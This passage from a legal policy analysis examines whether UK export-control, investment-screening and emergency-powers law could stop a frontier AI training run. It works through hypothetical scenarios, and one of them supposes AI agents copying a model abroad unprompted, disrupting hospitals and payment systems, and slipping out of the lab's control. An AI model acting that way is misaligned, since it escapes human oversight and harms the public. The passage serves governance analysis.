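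Version B has the same gap and another. Some of the saved copies that the agents run on may already be abroad, and an agent might copy the model to a foreign server without being told to. Export offences apply to people and companies, so prosecutors would have to show that one of them was responsible for the transfer. As weights are not a listed item, there might be no offence to prosecute.

Transferring the weights in version C is an export, though today's rules would probably allow it. The engineers need no licence if the weights are going to the lab's own parent company in the United States and no one intends to use the weights in a weapons programme. To stop the transfer, a minister would have to make a new control order. That order would be on firm legal ground, because section 2 covers sending weights from England to another country.

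An export control order against a particular transfer would usually come too late, so the control would need to be in place before the training run started. Ministers signed *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2025* on 28 April, laid them before Parliament the next day and brought them into force on 20 May. The three-week gap is a convention that ministers can set aside in an urgent case, but they would still have to know about the transfer first. If the saved copy is 5 terabytes and the line carries 10 gigabits a second, the upload takes a little over an hour and happens without a customs officer seeing it.

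A standing control would also need carefully drafted exceptions. On 25 June 2026 the government introduced an open general licence, which lets any exporter that meets its conditions make dual-use exports to low-risk destinations. Baker McKenzie's *UK introduces new open general export licence for dual use items* (2026) lists EU countries, the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan among those destinations. If ministers added model weights to the dual-use list without excluding them from this licence, an American lab could lawfully send its weights to the United States. Excluding them would block technology transfers to Britain's closest ally, on which AISI depends for access to models.

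If ministers make the order anyway and it takes effect before the upload, the lab can still finish on day 100, but the model cannot leave England without a licence. Few companies would spend hundreds of millions of pounds on such a model, so the lab might well agree to pause in return for a licence. Ministers could reasonably refuse to decide on an application until AISI has tested the model, on the grounds that tests mean little while the weights change every day. This is probably the most pressure the Act can lawfully put on a run in progress. The lab could refuse to pause, though, and use the finished model in England for research on the next one.

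The other half of version C, selling the company to a foreign buyer, involves no export if the machines and weights stay where they are, because the buyer acquires shares. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 determines whether ministers can intervene in that sale, or in a licence of the weights that amounts to an acquisition.

### Could ministers stretch the Act to cover training itself?

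The definitions are broad enough that a government lawyer could argue export controls cover training inside the UK. The simplest argument relies on transfers within the country. Weights and training code are technology, and the lab is foreign-owned and will almost certainly use them abroad, so the condition about foreign use is met. Training moves enormous amounts of this information, as engineers send code to the data centre, machines load data from storage, and thousands of chips exchange results while adjusting the weights. An order under section 2 could forbid all such transfers for models above a certain size. If ministers limited the order to 12 months, it would not need to serve one of the permitted purposes.

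The argument is weakest on whether anything is transferred. Section 2 covers a transfer from one person or place to another, and by day 40 the lab has its code, data and weights in one building under its own control. A judge would have to accept that two racks in the same hall are different places. The Act extends "place" to vehicles, ships and aircraft, which suggests that Parliament meant locations in the ordinary sense. A lab would be more exposed if it spread the run across two English sites, because information has to pass between them, or if it kept backup copies in a second building. In either case, it could avoid the order by moving everything into one building, if there is room.

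Controls on technical assistance might also reach training inside the UK. Article 19 of the Export Control Order 2008 forbids assistance "to a person or place outside" the UK for WMD purposes. Ministers evidently read "provision outside the United Kingdom" in the Act as including help that someone in Britain gives to a person abroad. In the example run, the lab is foreign-owned. If its foreign parent signed the lease, the English landlord is arguably providing technical services to a person outside the UK by keeping the machines powered, cooled and connected. Ministers could forbid those services for frontier training, alongside a control on the weights.

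I think this argument is harder for the lab to answer, because it does not depend on treating racks as places. The lab would answer that the landlord provides the service in England, where the machines are, and that having a foreign customer does not put a building in Essex outside the UK. It could also transfer the lease to its British subsidiary. Ministers would reply that the subsidiary just passes the benefit to its parent, and the court would have to decide how far "indirectly" can go.

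The trade power covers acquiring and disposing of goods but not using them, so it would not reach a lab that acquired its chips before day 1. Ministers might still use it to ban hiring chips inside England. Chips are already subject to export control, and they might say the ban is "connected with" that control because it prevents foreign labs from getting round it by renting chips here. That would be quite a sensible anti-avoidance rule, but a cloud customer may not be hiring goods at all, since it sends work to a chip without taking possession of it. The present trade controls would not cover such hiring. According to the UK government's guide *Export Control Order 2008*, they concern trade in military equipment between overseas countries.

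Any of these orders would be challenged in court, and the judge would consider what the Act is for. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that ministers must use a power to promote the policy of the Act that grants it. The long title of the 2002 Act, its official summary of purpose, refers to exports, technology transfer, technical assistance overseas and trade in controlled goods. An order whose real aim was to switch off computers in England would look like a misuse of the Act's powers. The court would also consider *Ahmed*, in which the Supreme Court quashed asset-freezing orders.

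Ministers almost certainly couldn't use section 7 of the Export Control Act to amend the Act itself and add training to the list of things they can control, even though the section says a control order may "amend, repeal or revoke" provisions of any Act. The section lets ministers make related changes to other laws when they make a control order, and that order must itself be valid. Courts also read powers to change Acts of Parliament narrowly, as the Supreme Court did in 2016 when it quashed a residence test for legal aid.

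An order of doubtful legality could still stop training for a while. People generally have to treat an order as valid until a court says otherwise, and in *Hoffmann-La Roche v Secretary of State for Trade and Industry* (1974) the House of Lords was reluctant to let a company ignore a price control order while challenging it. A judge could suspend an order quickly if the lab had a strong case and was losing millions of pounds a day. If the judge declined, the training run might stay stopped for weeks. A government that used an order it knew was probably unlawful to gain time would be acting dishonestly, and could expect its own law officers to object. It would also give other labs reason to trust British law less.

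### Slowing a run indirectly

A frontier lab depends on people and suppliers abroad even when its computation stays in England, so an export control could disrupt a training run without applying to the training itself. Remote access is the most immediate case. Engineers abroad can manage the example run only if they receive information such as error logs, measurements of progress and perhaps saved copies of the model. All of that is technology under the Act, and it leaves the UK. The dual-use regulation already treats making controlled technology available electronically to someone abroad as an export, so an order covering these transfers would not be a great departure from existing law.

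It would slow the present run, at least for a few days. The lab's engineers in other countries could no longer monitor the machines, and a fault they normally fix in an hour might wait until someone on site worked it out. But the lab could fly the engineers to England. British export control depends mainly on where the information goes, and no British rule automatically treats telling a foreign colleague in the same room as an export. Ministers could try to control the conversation on the ground that the colleague may use the knowledge abroad, but that would be very hard to enforce inside an office.

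Restricting foreign customers would affect a run in progress even less. When someone in Paris puts a question to a model in England, only the answer is sent abroad, while the weights stay in England. Ministers could in theory define the answers as technology and require a licence to export them. That would cut the lab's income and make its next run harder to pay for, but the current run is already funded. Foreign customers also export nothing when they rent time on an English computer to train their own models. The chips stay in England, so the export entries for advanced chips do not apply to this arrangement, which the example run uses.

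Assistance controls affect training runs in other countries that depend on British staff. Article 19 applies to people in the UK who help someone abroad and to United Kingdom persons who give the help from another country. The UK government's guide *Supplementary WMD end use controls* confirms that both groups need a licence for technical assistance with any WMD-related activity. The article does not apply to engineers in London who direct a training run in Iowa unless someone intends the model for such weapons. A new order under section 3 could cover help with any foreign frontier run, provided that the order was tied to a control on exports or transfers. It might disrupt Google DeepMind considerably, but it would not restrict training on a cluster in England, and the obvious way for a company to comply would be to move the work to its American employees.

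Unlike export controls, import controls apply where the UK is most dependent on other countries. It has no factory that makes leading AI chips, so it must import all of them. Section 15 of the 2002 Act repealed the 1939 Act's export provisions but left its power over imports in place. Parliament had already amended the 1939 Act in 1990 so that it no longer depended on the wartime emergency, and officials still license imports of firearms and some other goods under a 1954 order.

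Scott's criticisms led Parliament to limit the purposes of export control, but the import power kept its original breadth. Ministers can still make whatever provision they think "expedient" to ban or regulate imports of any description of goods, and they don't need an emergency or a listed purpose. A challenge based on *Ahmed* would be weaker here than under the 2002 Act, because a ban on importing chips is plainly a control on imports. Ministers could ban imports of chips above a chosen level of performance and license hospitals, universities and anyone else they trusted to import them. Other countries might complain under world trade rules, which restrict import bans but make an exception for security.

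An import ban of this sort could stop a future training run by preventing a new frontier data centre from opening. It is the only one of these powers that could do so without a dispute over what the Act means. It would have almost no effect on the example run, because the chips are already installed and the operator will have spares. On day 101, the lab could start another run on the same machines. The ban would constrain the lab only when it wanted more chips or better ones.

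## Can the National Security and Investment Act stop a company from training a model?

The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* depends on somebody gaining control of a company or an asset. Unlike export control, it does not require anything to cross a border. Its long title refers to national security risks "arising from the acquisition of control". Training a model is not an acquisition, at least in the ordinary sense of the word. If a lab had owned its building and chips for years, and nobody was buying the lab, ministers could not use the Act however dangerous the model looked.

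The lab in the example run is a tenant, though. Under the Act, a person can gain control of an asset by acquiring a right to use it, and a lease of a building full of chips seems to give the tenant that right. No minister is known to have used the Act against a training run in this way, but the argument stays closer to the wording of the law than any of the attempts to stretch export control do.

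### From trigger event to final order

The Act came into force on 4 January 2022. It gives its powers to the Secretary of State, but ministers at the Cabinet Office now take the decisions. According to White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026), Louise Haigh took over this role in July 2026. The Act does not define national security, as Ashurst's *UK National Security and Investment Control Regime* points out. It applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones.

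The process begins with a trigger event, when a person gains control of an entity or asset. For a company, this usually means a buyer's share of the stock or votes passes 25%, 50% or 75%. A smaller stake also counts if it lets the buyer "materially" influence the company's policy. Assets include land, physical objects, and ideas or information with economic value, such as algorithms, databases and software. Under section 9, a person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right or interest that lets them use it, use it more than before, or direct how it is used.

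Anyone taking more than 25% of a company that does certain work in one of 17 sensitive sectors must notify the government and wait for approval. A purchase completed without approval is void, and the buyer commits an offence. Notification is voluntary for other deals, which under the present rules include all asset purchases. Companies still notify the government of some of these deals because clearance stops ministers from reopening them later.

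Ministers can call in a deal, even if nobody has notified it, if they reasonably suspect that a trigger event has happened or is planned and that it may create a risk to national security. Once the event has happened, they have six months from the day they learn of it to call it in, and normally no more than five years from the event. They can call in each event only once. The power covers only events on or after 12 November 2020, so ministers cannot call in Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind.

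Section 3 requires ministers to publish a statement of how they expect to use the call-in power. The first appeared on 2 November 2021, according to HSF Kramer's *UK National Security Act 2021* (2021), and ministers revised it in 2024. The statement focuses on what the target does, who the buyer is and how much control the buyer would get. It also suggests that ministers will rarely call in acquisitions of assets, and will do so much less often than for acquisitions of companies. Ministers must have regard to the statement, but under the Act it does not limit their power.

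After a call-in, ministers have 30 working days to assess the deal. They can take another 45 if they reasonably believe there is a risk and need more time. Any further extension requires the buyer's agreement. These periods pause while someone answers a formal demand for information or evidence. Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) gives the median times for the year to March 2026.

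| Step | Time limit in the Act | Median in 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a compulsory notification | As soon as reasonably practicable | 11 working days |
| Call in the deal or clear it | 30 working days after acceptance | 29 working days |
| Clear a deal after calling it in | 30 working days, plus 45, plus any agreed extension | 24 working days (47 calendar days) |
| Make a final order after calling it in | The same | 69 working days (97 calendar days) |

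While assessing a deal, ministers can make an interim order to stop "pre-emptive action", meaning action that might prejudice the minister's functions in relation to the call-in. The order typically keeps the two businesses separate until ministers decide. They must then either clear the deal or make a final order, which can block it, undo it or allow it on conditions.

Anyone who disobeys an interim or final order without a reasonable excuse can go to prison for up to five years. Ministers can instead impose a penalty of up to £10 million or 5% of the business's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and add a daily penalty of up to £200,000 or 0.1% of turnover. For a lab with a turnover of £10 billion, the maximum would be £500 million plus £10 million a day, far more than the roughly $2 million a day it would lose by leaving the example data centre idle. Turnover includes that of businesses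 the offender owns or controls, but not that of its parent. Ministers would therefore want to address an order to the foreign parent as well as to a small English subsidiary.

Enforcement has been lenient in practice. *It's that time of the year again* (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government found 42 "potential offences" of completing a deal without approval in 2025-26. It imposed no penalties and asked the companies to show that they had taken steps to prevent a repeat. Most of these were presumably failures to file a form, and a lab that defied an order to stop a dangerous training run could expect harsher treatment.

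### How often ministers intervene

The government received 1,324 notifications in 2025-26, up from 1,143 the year before. It called in 60 deals, six of which nobody had notified, and made nine final orders. Dechert counts one of these orders as an outright block and eight as approvals with conditions. The law firm Katten (2026) says buyers should expect conditions such as information-security controls and limits on transferring intellectual property or data.

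Artificial intelligence was not one of the three largest sectors for notifications, so its share was at most 20%. Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) lists five of the nine final orders under advanced materials, three under data infrastructure, two under military and dual-use technology, one under defence and none under AI. (A deal can belong to several sectors.) In the previous year, AI accounted for 29%, or about ten, of the 35 cases that ministers called in and then closed without an order, according to the UK government's annual report, *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2025). So ministers do look at AI companies under the Act, but there is little sign that they have found much to object to.

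The three data infrastructure orders probably had nothing to do with AI training, because under the 2021 rules that sector covers companies that process, store or transmit data for public bodies. The government publishes a notice of each final order but has no duty to publish anything about an individual deal before then, according to the UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021*. So ministers could have called in the lease of an AI data centre and cleared it without the public finding out.

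### Is a general-purpose model in the AI sector?

Ministers set the 17 sectors in regulations made in 2021. The AI sector covers a company that does "research into artificial intelligence" or is "developing or producing goods, software or technology that use artificial intelligence". The definition of AI is wide enough to include any large language model. It covers training software to interpret data in a way that approximates cognitive abilities, including reasoning, learning, planning and problem solving, and to make predictions or decisions.

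The restriction is in the purposes. The company must be doing the work for at least one of three:

- identifying or tracking objects, people or events;
- advanced robotics;
- cyber security.

A frontier lab doesn't fit neatly into this list. Its model can probably identify the objects in a photograph, but the lab could say that it is building a general assistant and that recognising objects is just one of the things the assistant happens to do. The regulations apply based on the purpose of the work, and something a model can do may not be a purpose of the work. But the purpose doesn't have to be the only one or the main one. A lab that trains its model to find flaws in software so that customers can fix them is doing some of its work for cyber security. The regulations define cyber security in terms of protecting systems, so a model would not qualify just because it was good at breaking into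 them.

Most frontier labs would probably fall within the sector through one product or another. A buyer's lawyers would be unlikely to risk assuming otherwise, because if they were wrong the purchase would be void and their client would have committed an offence. Ministers could probably remove the doubt by adding frontier weights to the export control lists, because the military and dual-use sector covers companies that develop technology on those lists.

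The UK government's consultation paper *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2025) proposed deleting the three purposes from the definition of the AI sector. Under the draft, a company would be in the sector if it developed or modified technology using an AI system with the intention of creating a new system, improving one, giving it new capabilities or making it compute faster. Companies that test AI systems for safety or security would also be covered. Businesses that only use a consumer AI product in their internal processes would no longer be covered. Officials expected the changes to reduce notifications by between one and ten a year.

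Some of the 25 people and organisations that commented on the AI proposal still thought it too broad, and some wanted a threshold based on computing power. In March 2026 the UK government published a response under the same title. The government promised to concentrate on companies that "create or modify the AI systems themselves" and to exclude those that license somebody else's, but it did not adopt the computing threshold. A frontier lab would clearly fall within the new definition.

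Dechert noted in July 2026 that the government had yet to introduce the new regulations, and Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom government publishes the fifth annual report* (2026) still described the reforms as expected on 5 August. Gowling WLG's *UK National Security And Investment Act Reforms* (2026) points out that the existing rules stay in force until ministers replace them. Unless ministers have acted since the summer, a buyer still has to work with the three purposes.

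Under both the old and the new wording, the definition of the AI sector determines only whether a buyer must seek approval before buying a lab. Ministers can call in the sale even if the lab is in no listed sector, and a lab in the AI sector would not need approval to train a model.

### Selling the lab

In version C of the example run, the lab's owners are selling it to a foreign buyer. Parliament had this kind of deal in mind, and ministers can call it in. If the buyer signs and notifies the government on day 40, and each step takes the median time, the government would accept the notification around day 55, call in the sale around day 96 and make a final order around day 193, well after the training run ends on day 100. Ministers could move much faster by calling in the sale as soon as they heard of it, and the Act doesn't require them to use the whole assessment period.

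However quickly ministers acted, an order about the sale would probably not stop the training run. They would be worried about the buyer getting the model, so they would block the sale or make the buyer keep the weights in the UK under the control of vetted staff. If they blocked the sale, the existing owners would keep the lab and continue training. While ministers were deciding, an interim order could forbid the lab to give the buyer a copy of the weights. Extending that order to the training would be hard to justify, because the lab had planned the run before the buyer came along and continuing it wouldn't make it harder to block the sale.

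Ministers might instead try allowing the sale on condition that the lab does not continue the training run without their consent. That could be proportionate if the buyer was likely to put the model to military use. But the parties could then abandon the sale, as happened in four called-in cases in 2025-26, and there would no longer be an acquisition to attach the condition to.

A buyer that has already completed its purchase cannot escape this way. In July 2021 Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, bought the 86% of Newport Wafer Fab, Britain's largest chip factory, that it did not already own. Ministers called in the purchase in May 2022 and, 175 days later, ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the factory. They feared that Nexperia might bring a more sensitive kind of chip-making to the site, and that technical know-how from Newport and the surrounding industry might leak.

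The Newport order is useful to a minister thinking about AI because the risk was what the new owner might do with the factory after buying it. But the order required a change of owner, and the factory kept making chips throughout. Nexperia eventually sold it to Vishay, an American company.

Final orders can also regulate how a company runs itself. In January 2024, ministers let the Emirati telecoms group e& keep a stake of just under 15% in Vodafone. Their conditions included a new committee at Vodafone to oversee work affecting national security. Because the stake was below 25%, ministers relied on the material influence test. A foreign fund that invested in a frontier lab in return for a board seat might meet the same test. Ministers could then block the investment and leave the lab short of money for its next training run, but they could not recover money already spent on the current one.

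### Is renting the chips an acquisition?

Versions A and B appear to meet every element of section 9 even though nobody is buying the lab, because the lab must at some point have acquired the right to use the data centre. The building is land and the chips are physical objects, and both are qualifying assets when they are in the UK. The lease is a right in relation to them that lets the lab use them.

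Ministers' first final order under the Act blocked a deal that was even less like a takeover than a tenancy is. In July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. HFW's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* lists the order as concerning "know-how related to SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7", which are sensors that process an image on the chip that captures it. Ministers thought the technology could have military uses. The Act applied even though the university was only granting a right to use the technology, not selling it.

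The example is less clear if the lab is a cloud customer that neither leases the building nor possesses the chips. The cloud company would argue that it operates the machines itself and sells the results. But section 9 covers a person who can use an asset or "direct or control how the asset is used", and a customer with 20,000 chips reserved for 100 days decides what every one of them computes. A customer who rents whichever chips are free for an afternoon has a weaker connection with any particular chip, and a court might find that the customer had no right in relation to one.

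This reading makes every small business that rents a server a potential subject of national security review, and the lab could object to that. But the Act is already that broad. For example, a company that buys a van for its business gains control of a qualifying asset. Parliament relied on the requirement of a national security risk, the section 3 statement and ministers' lack of interest to keep such purchases from being reviewed.

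Timing is a more serious difficulty. Installing and testing thousands of chips takes months, and ministers who want AI investment often announce these projects themselves, so they would struggle to claim they didn't know about them. If the lab's lease began five months before training did, and ministers knew about it that day, their six months would run out around day 32, before the worrying test result in version A arrives on day 40.

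A careful lab could close the call-in window even earlier by voluntarily notifying the government of the lease. The government would have 30 working days after accepting the notice to call the lease in, and would be deciding before the model existed. If it cleared the lease, it could not call it in later because of new evidence about the model. It could reopen the matter only if false or misleading information from the lab had materially affected its decision, for example if the lab had falsely claimed that it would use the chips only to run finished models for customers.

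Ministers would get another chance to intervene if the lab added chips, as frontier labs tend to do. Section 9 covers gaining the ability to use an asset "to a greater extent", so a second hall of chips on day 30 would be a new trigger event with its own six-month period. But an order about the second hall would have to address the risk from that hall, and the lab might be able to finish training in the first.

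Ministers could not use the Act to stop training at a lab that had bought its site and machines outright several years ago. They would need a power that does not depend on an acquisition, such as the national security directions in the Cyber Bill.

### Could an order then forbid the training?

If ministers call in the lease in time, on day 41, they would want an interim order the same day. The Act lets them make one requiring a person "to do, or not to do, particular things" if they reasonably consider it necessary and proportionate for dealing with pre-emptive action.

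The case for a halt is stronger here than in the sale of the lab. After the call-in, the minister has to decide whether the lab should be able to use these chips and on what terms. If the lab keeps training for another 60 days, it will have a finished model, and an order ending the lease will come too late to prevent the risk. Continuing the run could therefore count as action that prejudices the minister's functions. The lab would argue that Parliament meant things like merging two companies' staff or shipping machinery abroad, and that using rented premises in the ordinary way is not "pre-emptive". A judge could rule either way, although the definition is wide and depends only on whether the action "might" prejudice the decision.

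If the interim order survived, it could last until the assessment ended. With the 45-day extension, that would be about day 146, or later if the clock stopped. Ministers could also demand test results from the lab and details of who has copies of the weights, if the demand was proportionate to the decision they had to make.

To make a final order, ministers must be satisfied "on the balance of probabilities" that a risk to national security has arisen, or would arise, "from the trigger event". The order's requirements must be necessary and proportionate for preventing, remedying or mitigating that risk. The lab's best defence would be that the risk arises from the model and the lab's own training methods, and that the lease only determines where the training happens. The lab might have rented the same number of chips in Norway and produced the same model.

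Ministers have a good answer, because the Act defines control of an asset as the ability to use it, so a risk that arises from gaining control must include a risk from the use. Otherwise the Act could hardly apply to assets, since a building or a sensor design threatens no one until somebody uses it. The Manchester order rested on what the Chinese company might do with the technology. What the lab might have done in Norway would not matter if it actually got the chips through the lease in England.

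A court would be unlikely to question ministers' judgment that the model was dangerous. In the leading case, ministers ordered LetterOne, an investment company founded by Russian businessmen, to sell Upp, a small broadband company in the east of England. They made the order in December 2022 because of who ultimately owned LetterOne and how Upp's network might be exploited. LetterOne argued that the process had been unfair and that a forced sale was disproportionate. The High Court rejected the challenge in November 2024, leaving ministers wide latitude in assessing the risk and choosing the remedy.

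*LetterOne* would help ministers less with the meaning of the Act, because nobody disputed that LetterOne had bought a company, and the worry was about LetterOne's owners. In version A the lab might be American, with owners no one objects to, and ministers would be objecting to its behaviour. A judge might decide that they were using a law about acquisitions to regulate computing, which would raise the same *Padfield* problem as stretching the Export Control Act. The section 3 statement would not help them either, because little in it suggests that ministers would call in a lease to a friendly tenant because of the tenant's research.

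I expect ministers would have the stronger argument on the Act's wording but be more open to challenge on its purpose. They would improve their chances by seeking less than a permanent ban. An order could pause the training run until AISI had tested the saved copy, then let it continue with an independent engineer on site, because the Act allows ministers to appoint someone to supervise activities. With the Treasury's consent, they could also give the company financial help after a final order, which might offset some of the cost of the pause.

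Such an order would have unusually wide reach. It can bind any "description of person", so ministers could impose it on the landlord as well as the lab, and the landlord could shut down the machines. It can also apply to conduct abroad by a British company or by anyone carrying on business in the UK, so ministers could bar the lab from resuming the run in another country from its day-40 copy. They would struggle to enforce this against a parent company in California, but the lab's British staff, offices and customers would give the parent a reason to comply. Unless ministers set an end date, the order would last until they revoked it.

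In version B, ministers could use the same order to make the lab shut down the agents running from saved copies, if they could show that the model was trained on the leased chips. The order would have no effect on agents that the lab had lost control of.

The Act's definition of assets includes physical objects outside the UK if someone uses them "in connection with" activities in the UK, so chips in Iowa directed by researchers in London could qualify. If a London lab took a new lease on an American cluster, ministers could in theory call in the lease, but it is hard to imagine them trying this without the US government's agreement.

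### Licensing or moving the weights

Weights are information with economic value, and the Manchester order shows that a licence to use information can be a trigger event. In the other half of version C, the engineers are about to send partly trained weights abroad. Ministers could call in that transfer if it would give another company a new right to use the weights, and an interim order could then freeze the transfer the same day. This could be quicker than writing an export control for weights, because it needs no new legislation and can apply to a single company.

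A transfer within the same corporate group is a harder case. If the American parent already owns the weights, copying them to California gives it no new right. If the English subsidiary owns them and licenses them to the parent, the licence may be a trigger event, because section 10 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* can treat a parent as acquiring something its subsidiary already holds. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the government has discussed exempting some internal reorganisations from compulsory notification, but ministers would still be able to call them in.

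A court would almost certainly reject the theory that training is itself an acquisition, with the lab acquiring new weights every time the chips adjust them. The lab does end up owning valuable information that it didn't own before, but it made that information and didn't acquire it from anyone. The Act's provisions are consistently written for transactions, with an acquirer on one side and usually a seller on the other. If making something counted as acquiring it, every company that wrote software or designed a product would constantly be causing trigger events.

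### Making large leases notifiable

Most of the problems with the lease argument arise because ministers would be using it after training has started. Section 6 would let them require approval before a lease takes effect, because the regulations that list the sensitive sectors can also cover gaining control of assets "of a specified description". No regulation covers assets yet. Ministers wouldn't need a new Act to change this, only Parliament's approval for a regulation that describes a cluster by its number of chips or total performance. They could set the threshold high enough to exclude hospitals and universities.

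A lab would then have to notify the government before it rented or bought a cluster above the threshold, and any lease it completed without approval would be void. Ministers could clear most of these deals. If they found a risk to national security, they could approve the lease on conditions, such as the lab giving AISI a saved copy of the model at intervals and stopping training if ministers asked. They could change the conditions as they learned more about the models.

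The government plans to bring amending regulations to Parliament that will add data centres run by third parties to the data infrastructure sector. In its March response, it refused to exempt small data centres. The change will make the sale of a data centre company notifiable, but it won't affect the company's customers, who do the training.

The change would add work for the office that handles notifications, which had 78 waiting for acceptance or rejection at the end of March 2026, up from 33 a year earlier. Cloud companies would want to know exactly which contracts counted. Before attaching conditions to a lease, ministers would have to show that a risk was more likely than not, when the lab hadn't yet trained anything. That would be easier to show for a lab with a record of breaking its own safety rules than for a new one. The change wouldn't cover clusters already in use until somebody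 sold, rented or expanded them, so the example run, on day 40, would carry on.

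## When could ministers make emergency regulations about AI?

Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets the government make temporary law, called emergency regulations, without asking Parliament first. The regulations can prohibit almost any activity, so they could cover model training even if nothing crosses a border or changes hands, such as at a lab that has owned its building and chips for years. But ministers can use Part 2 only when there is an emergency, and they have never done so.

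The Act replaced the Emergency Powers Act 1920, which governments had used mostly during strikes. An official guide, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, traces the new law to the fuel crisis and floods of 2000 and the foot-and-mouth outbreak of 2001. Parliament didn't have AI agents in mind, but it defined an emergency mainly by the damage it threatens, so in most cases it doesn't matter whether the cause is a flood or a computer program.

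### Which harms count

Under section 19, an emergency is an event or situation that threatens serious damage of one of three kinds.

| Serious damage to | What the event or situation must involve | An AI case that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Human welfare in the UK or part of it | Loss of life; illness or injury; homelessness; damage to property; disruption of health services, transport, communications, or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel | Agents shut down hospital computers across a region |
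| The environment of the UK or part of it | Biological, chemical or radioactive contamination, or disruption or destruction of plant or animal life | Someone releases a crop disease designed with a model's help |
| The security of the UK | War or terrorism | A terrorist group uses a model to attack government networks |

An event counts as a threat to human welfare "only if it involves, causes or may cause" a harm on a fixed list. Loss of human control over an AI system is not on the list, so ministers would have to show that it might lead to a listed harm, such as deaths or power cuts. Theft of personal data or state secrets, however serious, is not on the list either.

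The Secretary of State can extend the list by order if both Houses of Parliament approve a draft, but only by adding the disruption of a particular "supply, system, facility or service". Ministers could use this power to add the disruption of cloud computing, but not the development of a dangerous model, because developing a model does not disrupt any of these.

The security ground in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires war or terrorism, so it is narrower than "national security" in the National Security and Investment Act 2021. The 2004 Act uses the definition of terrorism in the Terrorism Act 2000, which includes serious disruption of an electronic system, but only if the attacker is trying to influence a government or intimidate the public, and to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. A lab that recklessly trains a model to make money meets neither condition,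 so in most AI cases ministers would have to rely on a threat to human welfare.

The event itself can take place abroad, provided that it threatens damage in the UK.

### What Parliament meant by "threatens serious damage"

When the bill reached its last stage in the House of Lords in November 2004, Lord Lucas complained that its definition would cover threats nobody could take seriously. In the debate, published by UK Parliament, he imagined holding up an orange in Trafalgar Square and announcing that it was a nuclear bomb. He said he would be threatening serious damage without being a serious threat, and he wanted the definition to say "seriously threatens" instead.

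Lord Bassam, for the government, replied that the amendment would lower the threshold, because a very likely threat of minor damage would then qualify. He wanted the damage to be serious, and said the conditions for making regulations would deal with likelihood by ensuring that the threat was "credible". Viscount Goschen suggested "seriously threatens serious damage", which would have covered both likelihood and severity, but Lucas withdrew his amendment and the government's wording became law.

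Under the government's wording in that exchange, a small but real chance of a catastrophe can meet the definition, so a minister worried about AI would not have to show that a model will probably help kill people.

Lord Peyton asked when damage becomes serious, but did not get a clear answer. Bassam said that ministers would have to judge each case, and mentioned terrorist attacks, damage to infrastructure, extreme weather and foot-and-mouth disease. He did not think a heath fire alone would trigger the powers. These examples suggest that the powers are meant for regional or national disasters, so one hospital losing its appointment system for a day would probably not qualify.

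The government also removed the word "electronic" from the phrase "an electronic or other system of communication". Bassam explained that the shorter phrase plainly included electronic systems, and said that the failure of one could cause an emergency. An AI attack that brought down a phone network would therefore clearly be the kind of event ministers had in mind.

A judge could take some account of this. In *Pepper v Hart* (1992), the House of Lords allowed courts to consult a minister's statements to Parliament if an Act is ambiguous and the statement is clear. Bassam's explanation might meet that test, but the complaints of the peers who opposed him would not.

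### Who makes the regulations, and on what conditions

The King normally makes emergency regulations by Order in Council, a formal order issued on ministers' advice. If arranging one would cause serious delay, the Act lets the Prime Minister, a Secretary of State or the Commissioners of the Treasury make the regulations instead. A delay is serious if it might cause serious damage or seriously obstruct efforts to prevent it.

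Whoever makes the regulations must be satisfied that they meet three conditions in section 21:

1. An emergency "has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur".
2. It is necessary to make provision to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of the emergency.
3. The need for that provision is urgent.

Officials call the safeguards the "triple lock". The version in the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) combines necessity and urgency, and adds that the regulations must be appropriate and proportionate. The regulations must open with a statement describing the emergency and declaring that they meet the tests and respect human rights. A lab's lawyers would start with that statement, because the regulations can deal only with the emergency it describes.

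Ministers would also have to explain why they could not use an existing law. Under section 21's lenient test, new provision counts as necessary if relying on existing legislation would risk serious delay, if ministers can't find out in time whether that legislation applies, or if it "might be insufficiently effective". All three are likely in the example run. The legal doubts that make the export and investment Acts weak tools against a training run therefore make it easier to satisfy the necessity condition in Part 2.

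The lab could argue that ministers should first try calling in the lease under the 2021 Act and making an interim order. But the minister only has to believe, on reasonable grounds, that the interim order might not work, and the lab's lawyers would presumably already be arguing that the order was unlawful.

The word "satisfied" gives ministers some discretion, but the House of Lords held in *Secretary of State for Education v Tameside* (1976) that a minister who must be satisfied of something needs facts capable of supporting that view. For the example run, those facts would come mainly from AISI and the intelligence agencies.

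### Version B: harm has begun

The agents in version B are disrupting hospitals and payment systems. Health services and the supply of money are both on the list, so there is an emergency, and the need to act is urgent because the disruption has begun. Ministers could certainly make some regulations, such as an order to the lab to switch off every agent it controls.

Stopping the training is harder to justify, because the agents run from saved copies and would carry on without it. Ministers would need evidence linking the training to the emergency. The best evidence would be signs that the agents can reach the lab's storage, because each new saved copy could then make them more capable. The government might also argue that the lab has to find out what went wrong, and should use its engineers and chips for that instead of training a successor with the same fault.

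A judge would probably accept either argument if AISI supported it, since regulations need only address "an aspect or effect" of the emergency. A halt that lasted until the lab had contained the agents would be easier to defend than one with no such limit. The case for a halt would be much weaker if the lab could show that it had sealed off its new copies and that a separate team was dealing with the agents.

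Version C would not normally be an emergency. Selling a lab or sending its weights to a parent company threatens none of the listed harms, unless ministers have reason to think the recipient will use the model in an attack.

### Version A: is an emergency "about to occur"?

In version A, ministers have only the test results on the saved copy. Whether Part 2 applies depends on how imminent the harm must be.

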